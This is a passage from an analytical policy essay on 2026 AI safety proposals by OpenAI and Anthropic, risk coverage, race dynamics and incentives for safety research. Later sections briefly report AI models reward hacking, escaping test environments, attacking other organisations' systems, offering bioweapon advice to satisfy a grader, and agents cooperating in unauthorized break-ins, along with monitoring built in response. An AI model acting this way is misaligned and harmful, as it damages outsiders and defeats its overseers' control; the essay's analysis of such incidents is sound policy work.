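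Preemption is the provision that most clearly serves the companies' interests, because it would save money for every company that sells nationwide, whatever the federal standard is. Congress has not granted it so far.

#### The high bar for blocking a model

The public needs someone with the power to stop a model before it causes a catastrophe, and protection against officials who would abuse that power. The best evidence of an actual shift in policy is New York's removal of the ban on deploying high-risk models. This nearly meets the whole test for capture, but nobody has shown how much of the change was due to the companies and how much to doubts legislators would have had anyway.

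At the federal level, the shift so far is in Anthropic's requests. In June it asked for action on a significant risk, and in October it asked for a judge's finding of imminent catastrophe.

The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded from the draft that Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it, according to thezvi. The company has an unusually good excuse for that fear, since the Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February, even before the June suspension. A company can fear an abusive official without wanting to work against the public interest, and many people would share the fear.

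The excuse doesn't explain everything in the draft. A company worried only about the president could ask for published criteria, short deadlines and quick review by a judge. It would have no reason to restrain state courts and legislatures, as the draft did, because the president controls neither. The company might have feared conflicting orders from 50 states, but that is a business concern, which is close to the industry's interest as defined in the test.

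The November principles point the other way. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) objects that they would let regulators stop a company from training a model without showing imminent danger. According to Freedom Bunker, Sacks responded by asking whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for. He again called it regulatory capture, but he was pointing to a discrepancy between a strict essay and a lenient bill. If Anthropic lobbies for the lenient version when Congress takes up a bill in 2027, that will be much better evidence of corrosive capture than anything it has done to keep out startups.

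## Do the proposals cover the risks that regulators and researchers attend to?

The federal rules that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June 2026 address the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Regulators and researchers also take these risks seriously, although few laws mention automated AI research. But governments also regulate discrimination, privacy, fraud and children's chatbots, and many experts worry about unemployment and the concentration of power. Neither proposal would require developers to test for any of these other risks.

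### What existing laws cover

The proposals most resemble the American state laws on frontier models. CSIS found that every state bill it compared covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control. Anthropic's list includes biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. It also has no category for crimes such as theft or extortion, though a model that committed them by itself might count as out of control. Both companies add automated AI research, which is not among the risks CSIS found in the state bills.

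According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers who follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The American companies' proposals have no equivalent of the harmful manipulation category.

Developers must then look for other systemic risks, such as harm to democratic processes. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the areas they must consider: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. For each risk, the developer estimates its likelihood and severity, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is. A company therefore can't ignore a danger just because nobody put it on a list. But the company draws up the list of additional risks itself,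 so a careless company could leave some out.

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models, not to the systems that companies build with them, which other laws cover. The AI Act classes most hiring software as high-risk, but the resulting duties have not yet taken effect. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against applicants or workers, and requires them to disclose that they use it. California's SB 243, in force since the same month, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

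Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET have tried to measure which risks governments write about. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify over 950 laws, bills and other policy documents. An update CSET announced in April 2026 raised the number to over 1,000.

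The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the best-covered risks include security flaws in AI systems, loss of privacy, unreliable performance and lack of transparency. The least-covered are the welfare of AI systems, failures among interacting systems, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power, and environmental harm. "Governance failure" also ranked near the top for coverage, but the *AI Governance Map* warns against relying on that result because the language model misunderstood the category.

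Most of the documents are American, and many are only proposals, so the mapping is better evidence of what officials write about than of what the law requires. The test also used only six documents, and the researchers found that the language model sometimes overstated coverage. Still, the results suggest that governments and companies both say little about interacting systems or concentrated power. They differ most on privacy, which is among the risks governments cover best but is missing from the companies' proposals.

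### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

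On average, the experts estimated a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks, treated as one category, would cause a catastrophe if governments and companies added no new safeguards. Their estimates were 18% for concentrated power and about 17% for AI that pursues its own goals. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, these estimates fell to 12%, 11% and 9%. Three other risks stayed above 10% with safeguards: dangerous capabilities in general (12%), environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The rest, including discrimination, privacy and fraud, were between 5% and 10%.

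These numbers are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have estimated probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe.

The ranking is uncertain too. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so a different group judged each risk, and at most 34 experts rated environmental harm. Experts were also asked to pick their top three concerns from all 24 risks, which allows a better comparison. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the top three for 27% of experts, concentrated power for 24%, and disinformation and influence for 22%. Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities were each chosen by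 about 22%. The companies' proposals cover weapons and cyberattacks but omit concentrated power and disinformation and influence.

AI researchers in general worry about a similar mix. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Of these, 86% thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for AI making economic inequality worse. The respondents answered in late 2023, before models as capable as those of 2026 existed.

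The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and over 100 experts helped write, takes a middle course, covering biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and loss of control as well as crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, unreliable systems, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy and market concentration. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on emerging risks from the most capable systems, so companies aren't the only ones with a narrower focus.

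### What researchers publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability and sort them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses.

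One study of corporate and academic papers found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, most of which happens before release, while only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with what the researchers considered the most serious risks of models in use. These included persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and business liabilities such as copyright violations and false answers.

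The figure for universities was 6%, hardly better. Strauss and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to a lack of data, because only the companies have full records of how people use their models and what goes wrong. Their count leaves out work that companies don't publish, and a search of titles and abstracts misses papers that mention a risk only in the main text. But if the figures are roughly right, companies' published research neglects many of the same risks as their policy proposals do.

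The table compares the proposals with laws and research. The percentages are Saeri and colleagues' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, assuming practical safeguards. "Chapter" means the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a chapter on the topic.

| Risk | Company proposals | Laws in force | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI: both, plus radiological and nuclear; Anthropic: biological only | EU Code; California's SB 53 | 12%, combined with cyberattack; chapter |
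| Cyberattack | OpenAI and Anthropic | EU Code; SB 53; computer crime laws | 12%, combined with weapons; chapter |
| Loss of control | OpenAI and Anthropic | EU Code; SB 53 | 9%; chapter |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic | Not a category in SB 53 or one of the EU Code's four | Part of dangerous capabilities, 12% |
| Discrimination | No duties | Civil rights laws; Illinois law on AI in employment | 5–10%; companies publish little |
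| Privacy | No duties | EU data protection law; US laws for particular states and sectors | 5–10% |
| Fraud and deepfakes | No duties | Fraud laws; US law on removing intimate deepfakes | 5–10%; chapter |
| Harm to children | Separate statements; OpenAI endorsed a California chatbot bill | California's SB 243 | No separate estimate |
| Jobs | Separate Anthropic framework | Layoff notice and unemployment insurance; little specific to AI | 11%, combined with inequality; chapter |
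| Concentration of power | No duties | Competition laws | 11% |
| Failures among many interacting systems | Not named; partly loss of control | Very little | 5–10% |

The last row is surprising after the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack on another company. OpenAI's later request for monitoring of misaligned models would cover some cases like this. But many systems can also fail together without any being misaligned. For example, trading programs can set off a crash by reacting to one another's sales.

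### What the public fears

Respondents to opinion polls give more weight to jobs, misinformation and everyday harms. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, 77% that someone would use it to stir up political chaos, and 61% about how much electricity it uses.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 56% of the public but only 25% of AI experts were very or extremely concerned about job losses. In both groups, 55% were that concerned about biased decisions. Pew polled both groups before Mythos and the break-ins, so more people may now worry about cyberattacks.

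In a July 2026 newsletter for WIRED, Maxwell Zeff wrote that voters more often raise jobs, local data centers and the effects of chatbots on children than catastrophic risks. He found that AI companies had put much less political effort into state laws on these problems than into frontier safety laws. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told him the company was "eager to engage with lawmakers" on other issues and was already talking to them.

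Common fears can be a poor guide to what is dangerous, because few people have any experience of engineered viruses, while millions have used a chatbot or worried about losing a job. Voters' worries still matter for deciding what Congress should work on, since it has limited time and a frontier bill could use up much of the time it has for AI.

### Catastrophe as the definition of safety

Khan criticised OpenAI's blueprint for defining safety as the prevention of catastrophe. She pointed out that it omits privacy, discrimination, fraud, lost jobs and consumer harms. These harms prompt most AI regulation and create continuing compliance costs for a company that sells AI products. Khan called the narrow definition "defensible", because it covers the worst outcomes, but also "convenient", because it moves the burden from developers to the government.

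Anthropic defends its list of risks by saying it chose ones that are severe, hard to reverse, and plausible in the near future. It also says the list may need to change as people learn more about what frontier models can do.

Severity can't explain the whole list, because some of the omitted harms are very large. Under California's definition of catastrophic risk, the $1 billion in damage has to come from a single incident. If fraudsters used AI to steal $500 from each of four million people in separate scams, they would take $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. One participant in Saeri and colleagues' survey thought that unintended bias in hiring, insurance and lending would cost over $2 billion a year. If that guess is right, the definition would exclude this harm too, because it builds up from many small decisions.

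A better reason to treat sudden disasters differently is that they can be irreversible. Banks and police can respond to rising fraud, and a court can order an employer to compensate people it rejected unfairly, but nobody can undo an epidemic. However, concentrated power might be equally hard to reverse, because those who hold it can use it to block reforms.

#### Does other law cover the rest?

The companies can also argue that a frontier law doesn't need to cover everything. Civil rights laws already apply when employers use AI to choose staff, and fraud is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses. A small business could discriminate as easily with a cheap model as with a frontier one, so a law limited to frontier developers would be a poor remedy for discrimination.

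This argument is weakest for privacy in the United States. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how Congress adopted general privacy principles in 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. Congress then passed narrow laws for particular industries, including one that protects video rental records, passed after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. No general federal law limits what a company can do with personal data. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but want a new agency that would also protect data and promote competition.

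The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey also wanted developers to do more. They rated both developers of general-purpose models and governments as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all of the 24 risks. They reasoned that developers decide how a model works, while users and the public have little power to reduce the danger. A law that penalises only the employer using a biased hiring tool doesn't hold the developer responsible for the model that produced the bias.

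Adding the missing risks to a federal frontier bill could weaken protection, though, if the bill also overrides state law. A bill that covered discrimination and children's chatbots might replace the laws in Illinois and California with something weaker. A narrow federal law would leave more to the states, as both companies' June proposals would have done, but Khan expects lawsuits over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins. So people who want broader protection have reason to prefer a federal law that either covers few risks or lets states go further.

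#### The separate papers

Anthropic has proposals on other subjects. Its *Policy* page describes a framework for dealing with AI's effects on employment and a $350 million investment in policy trials, partnerships and related work. The company supports common child safety standards across the industry and doesn't offer Claude.ai to anyone under 18. It also promises to cover increases in electricity prices that its data centers cause.

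These are real commitments, but they differ from what Anthropic wants on catastrophic risk, where it asks the government to put legal duties on developers and penalize those who neglect them. On jobs, Anthropic describes a plan for the government to measure the effects of AI and improve public support for workers. The plan may be sensible, since no developer can run an unemployment insurance system. But Anthropic could withdraw its own spending at any time, and it has not campaigned for laws on jobs as it has for frontier safety laws.

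### Severity, measurement or commercial interest?

Companies might leave a risk out of their proposals because they think it less severe, because nobody can test for it well, or because regulating it would hurt their business. Each explanation fits some of the omissions.

Severity explains the list fairly well. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in the companies' proposals, the state laws, the EU Code and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose contributors mostly have no AI product to sell. But severity doesn't explain well why the list omits concentrated power, which the experts rated about as dangerous as AI that pursues its own goals. The reason may be practical, since a laboratory test can show whether a model will write malware but not whether a company will dominate an industry. Saeri and colleagues think competition policy and labour protections are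 better suited to such problems. Those are good reasons to keep concentrated power out of a testing law, but they don't explain why the companies have proposed so little about it elsewhere.

Ease of measurement is a poor explanation for which risks the companies list. OpenAI lists loss of control and recursive self-improvement, though neither has an accepted measure. The companies leave out discrimination, which is often easier to test. For example, an auditor can give a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often it prefers the man.

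Commercial interest could explain many of the omissions. Privacy violations, discrimination, harm to children and job losses can result from selling ordinary products to willing customers, while biological and cyber attacks come mainly from people whom companies don't want as customers. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies also have reason to avoid research that could reduce sales or bring on regulation. But commercial interest can't easily explain why the companies included automated AI research, which they are racing to do themselves. Universities and governments also have some of the same gaps. Companies may have influenced them, but that would be hard to prove.

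The EU requires developers to assess the risk of manipulation, and experts often name disinformation among their top concerns. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a major risk in its 2023 safety framework but dropped it in April 2025, preferring to deal with it through rules on how people may use its products. Researchers can measure a chatbot's persuasiveness by comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation, so difficulty of measurement doesn't explain that decision. Commercial interest might, because a company that sells chatbots to the public wants them to be engaging, and regulators could find it hard to separate engagement from manipulation. OpenAI might also believe that usage rules work better.

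Future events could help show why companies leave some risks out of their proposals. If they choose risks by severity, they should add a risk when strong evidence of large or irreversible harm appears, even if the new duty would be expensive. If measurement is the obstacle, they should add a risk soon after researchers develop a reliable test for it. If they keep leaving out a risk that is both severe and measurable, and also lobby against separate laws on it, commercial interest becomes the most likely explanation.

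Comparing companies could also help test whether commercial interests explain their positions. Strict rules on children's chatbots would affect Anthropic's business less than OpenAI's, since Anthropic's chatbot is for adults while ChatGPT is open to teenagers. If commercial interests alone determined which rules companies promote, Anthropic would be the one campaigning for these. So far, OpenAI has endorsed a California bill on companion chatbots for children, though only after the legislature had passed it, and Zeff found no major campaign by either company. This counts slightly against a purely commercial explanation.

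The best way to test why these gaps in research exist would be to give outside researchers records of how people use deployed models, with personal details removed. If academics then published much more on persuasion, medical errors and similar problems, a lack of data was probably holding them back. Companies already have these records, so a lack of data can't explain the gaps in their own research.

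## Why might companies do too little safety research, and how much do they do?

There are three economic reasons to expect a company to spend too little on safety research. Most of the harm that the research prevents would fall on other people, competitors can copy the results, and a company that spends time on safety can lose a race to them.

### Harm to outsiders and results that rivals can copy

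The larger a disaster, the larger the share of the harm that falls on people outside the company. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was soon worth about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That is roughly the most its shareholders could lose on their shares. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at $3,400 trillion. Suppose some research would reduce by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of a disaster that killed all of them. The research would be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans but only $1.3 billion to the shareholders as investors. Counting the lives of 100,000 shareholders and employees would add $1 billion.

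Any kind of research is less profitable if competitors can copy it. Suppose a new method for detecting deceptive models costs $50 million to develop and is worth $20 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $100 million, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $30 million, so each would rather wait for another to pay. When a company discovers how to make its models more capable, it can often keep the method secret and sell the improved models. It can keep a safety method secret too, but then a competitor without the method may have an accident that turns customers and Congress against the whole industry.

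In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants other companies to copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. That makes sense for a company that wants to reduce the total risk, but being copied gives a company that only wants profit no reason to pay for the research.

### Why both companies hurry

Suppose two companies compete for a $10 billion market. If both are careful or both hurry, they split it. If only one hurries, it gets $9 billion and the other gets $1 billion. Each hurried model costs each company $1 billion on average, because an accident would damage trust in both. The table shows what each company earns, in billions of dollars.

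| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 0, B: 8 |
| A hurries | A: 8, B: 0 | A: 3, B: 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by hurrying and 5 by being careful. If B hurries, A earns 3 by hurrying and nothing by being careful. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and earn 3 each, although they would earn 5 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

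The Stanford economist Charles Jones used that term for the AI race in an interview with Gilson (2026). He said a laboratory can reason that slowing down would change nothing, because the others would carry on, and that it might be safer than they are. A company can therefore race even if it cares about more than profit.

Anthropic has told investors something similar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would lose to its competitors if it didn't automate AI research, and that a slowdown would have to cover the whole industry.

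The dilemma would disappear if each hurried model cost each company more than $4 billion instead of $1 billion, because both would then do better by being careful whatever the other did. Much of the disagreement about whether companies need outside pressure is about how much an accident would cost the companies themselves.

### A race in which the leader can afford caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

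For example, a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5. A weaker team with capability 1.1 can beat it by lowering its safety to 0.5 and scoring 0.6. The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The stronger team can anticipate this and lower its own safety first. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

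The result depends partly on enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a competitor's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The result also depends on how much capability varies. If the maximum capability is high, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

The less obvious finding is that information can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with a maximum capability of 2.

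| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. Disaster is then possible only if the winner is weak, which requires all the teams to be weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader instead bases its safety level on its lead over the second team. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and wins with a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can take every precaution. Public information is therefore dangerous mainly when the race is close, which is how Amodei describes the race among American companies.

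In the model, disaster is always least likely when teams have no information, but it isn't always most likely when everything is public. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40% with no information, 73% if each team knows only its own capability, and 60% if everything is public.

This is a possible drawback of transparency laws, since a report on an unreleased model's dangers can also reveal its capabilities to competitors. But companies already learn a lot about each other from released models, benchmarks and people who change jobs, so a risk report might add little. Companies could also give the sensitive parts to a regulator in confidence. In the race model, safety is also only a sacrifice made in a single race, but real safety research can carry over to the next AI model and sometimes improves the product.

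### When regulating a race helps and when it harms

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied when companies would choose safety without being forced to. In their model, unsafe developers work faster than safe ones but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. A developer can always be safe, never be safe, or start out safe and then copy its opponent's last move. Developers copy whichever of these strategies earns more, as in Bova and colleagues' model of private regulators.

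When the prize is close, the outcome depends on how much faster unsafe developers work and how likely a disaster is. If they work 1.5 times as fast and everyone is unsafe, the gains arrive 1.5 times as quickly but are lost if there is a disaster. Safety is then better for the group if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%.

An individual developer needs a stronger reason to be safe than the group does, because an unsafe developer that races a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Regulation helps when the chance is between 33% and 78%, because the group would do better if everyone were safe, but everyone ends up unsafe. Above 78% regulation is unnecessary, and below 33% it reduces total gains by slowing down work that was worth the risk.

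The range in which regulation helps depends on how much time cutting corners saves. It is 9% to 70% if unsafe developers are only 10% faster, and 50% to 83% if they are twice as fast. The upper limit rises with more competitors, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

When the prize is far away, developers earn most of their money from intermediate products. They would lose that income if they were caught cutting corners on safety, so they mostly behave safely. Han and colleagues find that developers in this situation can be too cautious when the risk is low, and that less monitoring would then increase total gains.

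These thresholds would be far too permissive as a guide to AI law, because the disaster in the main version of the model harms only the unsafe developer. An extension shares the damage among the competitors but still leaves out people outside the race. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, safety is better for society once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. A simple calculation lowers that threshold to about 4% if a disaster also costs outsiders ten times the value of the prize. Regulation could still backfire below 4%, but that is a much smaller range of risks.

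### Reasons to do safety research anyway

Companies have some commercial reasons to make their models safer. Customers pay for reliable products, and a coding agent that cheats on its tests is both unreliable and a safety concern. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained models on people's ratings of their answers, a method that grew partly out of alignment research. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar method to build ChatGPT. Companies don't need a subsidy to develop safety methods that improve their products this much, but such methods can also speed up the AI race.

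A more recent example is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for completing them. If a task has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model the company deliberately trained on 80 environments with such loopholes. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, and was willing to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. Removing tasks with loopholes therefore makes a model safer as well as more useful.

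Even so, Anthropic didn't check its training environments enough. By spring 2026 it was adding them faster than its staff could check them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using. This is roughly what the race models predict. The company knew about the fault and had a commercial reason to fix it, but it let the backlog of unchecked environments grow until it had to stop.

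Accidents also harm the company that causes them. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic halted some of its security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It now has software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the problem in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies could have built such tools earlier. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, Anthropic's first incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, and the company began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

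The financial penalty for the accidents seems to have been small. Investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion on its first day of trading, less than four months after it disclosed the break-ins, though they might have valued it more highly if the break-ins hadn't happened.

Amodei thinks a good reputation can also create a "Race to the Top". He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This could plausibly spread practices that recruits can see, such as publishing risk reports, but recruits would find it hard to tell whether a company checks its training environments properly. Amodei also gives no figures, and he benefits if people believe his account.

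Companies have the strongest commercial reasons to do safety research on faults that customers meet often. Their reasons are much weaker for research on preventing a rare catastrophe, because a company could neglect it for years and earn just as much as a careful competitor.

### Counting papers, people and money

Nobody publishes a complete account of safety research, and the available figures measure different things. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, estimated in *The State of Global AI Safety Research* (2024) that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety. The share is about 12% in Strauss and colleagues' collection of papers on generative AI, but their category also includes reliability, and the companies in their sample employ many of the field's safety researchers. Neither figure includes unpublished work or shows how much a paper cost or whether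 it made any system safer.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide, 600 of them on technical research and the rest on subjects such as policy. He added up estimates for individual organisations, so the total could be well off. It would also leave out engineers who spend only part of the week making a product safer.

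Public and philanthropic funding is small by the industry's standards. The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and CAISI has $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest charitable funder in the field, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. These are budgets and offers for different periods, so they don't add up to an annual total.

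By comparison, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as CAISI's annual budget on these uses about every seven hours. The reported breakdown does not separate safety from other research. If 5% of the $5.93 billion went to safety, that would be almost $300 million in six months, far more than Open Philanthropy's offer. Companies could therefore be the largest funders of safety research while spending only a small share of their budgets on it.

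A company that reported the share of its spending that goes to safety research would still have to decide what to count. Repairing a training environment makes a model both safer and more capable, so one company could count the whole cost as safety research and another could count it as product development.

### How much would be worth spending?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so Jones asks what a similar willingness to pay would imply for spending to reduce it.

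He compares spending on safety with spending on everything else:

safety spending ÷ other consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first uses cautious guesses: an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk of extinction, and a value of life equal to 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its GDP on reducing the risk.

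His full model allows for diminishing returns. In the main case, the risk over ten years is 1%, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable risk. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people already alive. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

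Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the runs. In 33% of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, no spending would be justified if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

The effectiveness of spending is the least certain number. Economists have decades of evidence on what people pay to avoid dying, but nobody knows how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk from AI. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. Divided among McAleese's 1,100 people, that would be about $280 million each, and most of it would be wasted in the first year. Jones's argument supports a large increase, but it doesn't show how quickly the field could use the money. He counts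 lost output as spending in the Covid-19 comparison, so the total could also include output lost by delaying a risky model.

### Promises and what happened to them

#### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it didn't include computing power secured later. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the total.

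OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing half a dozen unnamed people, reported that month that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI may have used the computing power for safety work elsewhere in the company, but it published no figures that would confirm this.

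#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

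This is similar to the leading team's rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is to take more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic reasonably argues that if it paused alone, a less careful company could take the lead. But the original promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt the company, and in a close race the new policy may never require a pause.

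Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Outsiders can criticise the company for missing a goal, but missing one doesn't automatically stop training.

#### The staff moves and the delay

News reports in early September said that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented this alongside the company's response to the break-ins, but the moves started in April and were temporary. According to Anthropic's August 31 post, teams could return to their previous work once they met set criteria, and most had done so by early summer. The engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy, so their transfer shows little about how much alignment research Anthropic does. The product teams did stop developing most new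 features as a result.

The moves announced on November 30 are closer to safety research. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, dozens of technical employees had already moved from teams that train and run models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were to follow. Neither announcement gave the total number of safety staff before and after the moves, or how long the new group would stay.

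Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, which a company that always hurried would not have done. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The October prospectus had already disclosed a training delay over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The six-week delay went beyond what the February policy seemed to require, but Anthropic chose its length and can choose differently for the next model.

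## Which incentives would produce more safety research?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company could spend $10 million on a monitoring system for its next model that would cut expected harm by $50 million. Most of that harm would fall on outsiders, so the company would save only $5 million. It would lose $5 million on the project and so wouldn't go ahead, although society as a whole would gain $40 million. A government could pay part of the cost, make the company responsible for more of the harm, or forbid it to release the model until the system works.

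### One project under different rules

The table shows how each of these would change the company's decision, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Company pays | Company saves | Company's net gain | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 10 | 5 | −5 | None, because it doesn't go ahead |
| 50% subsidy | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50, if it goes ahead |
| Doubled liability | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50, if it goes ahead |
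| Release condition | 10 | 5 | −5, plus the value of the release | 50 |
| 50% subsidy, 40% of the spending relabelled | 1 | 3 | +2 | 30 |

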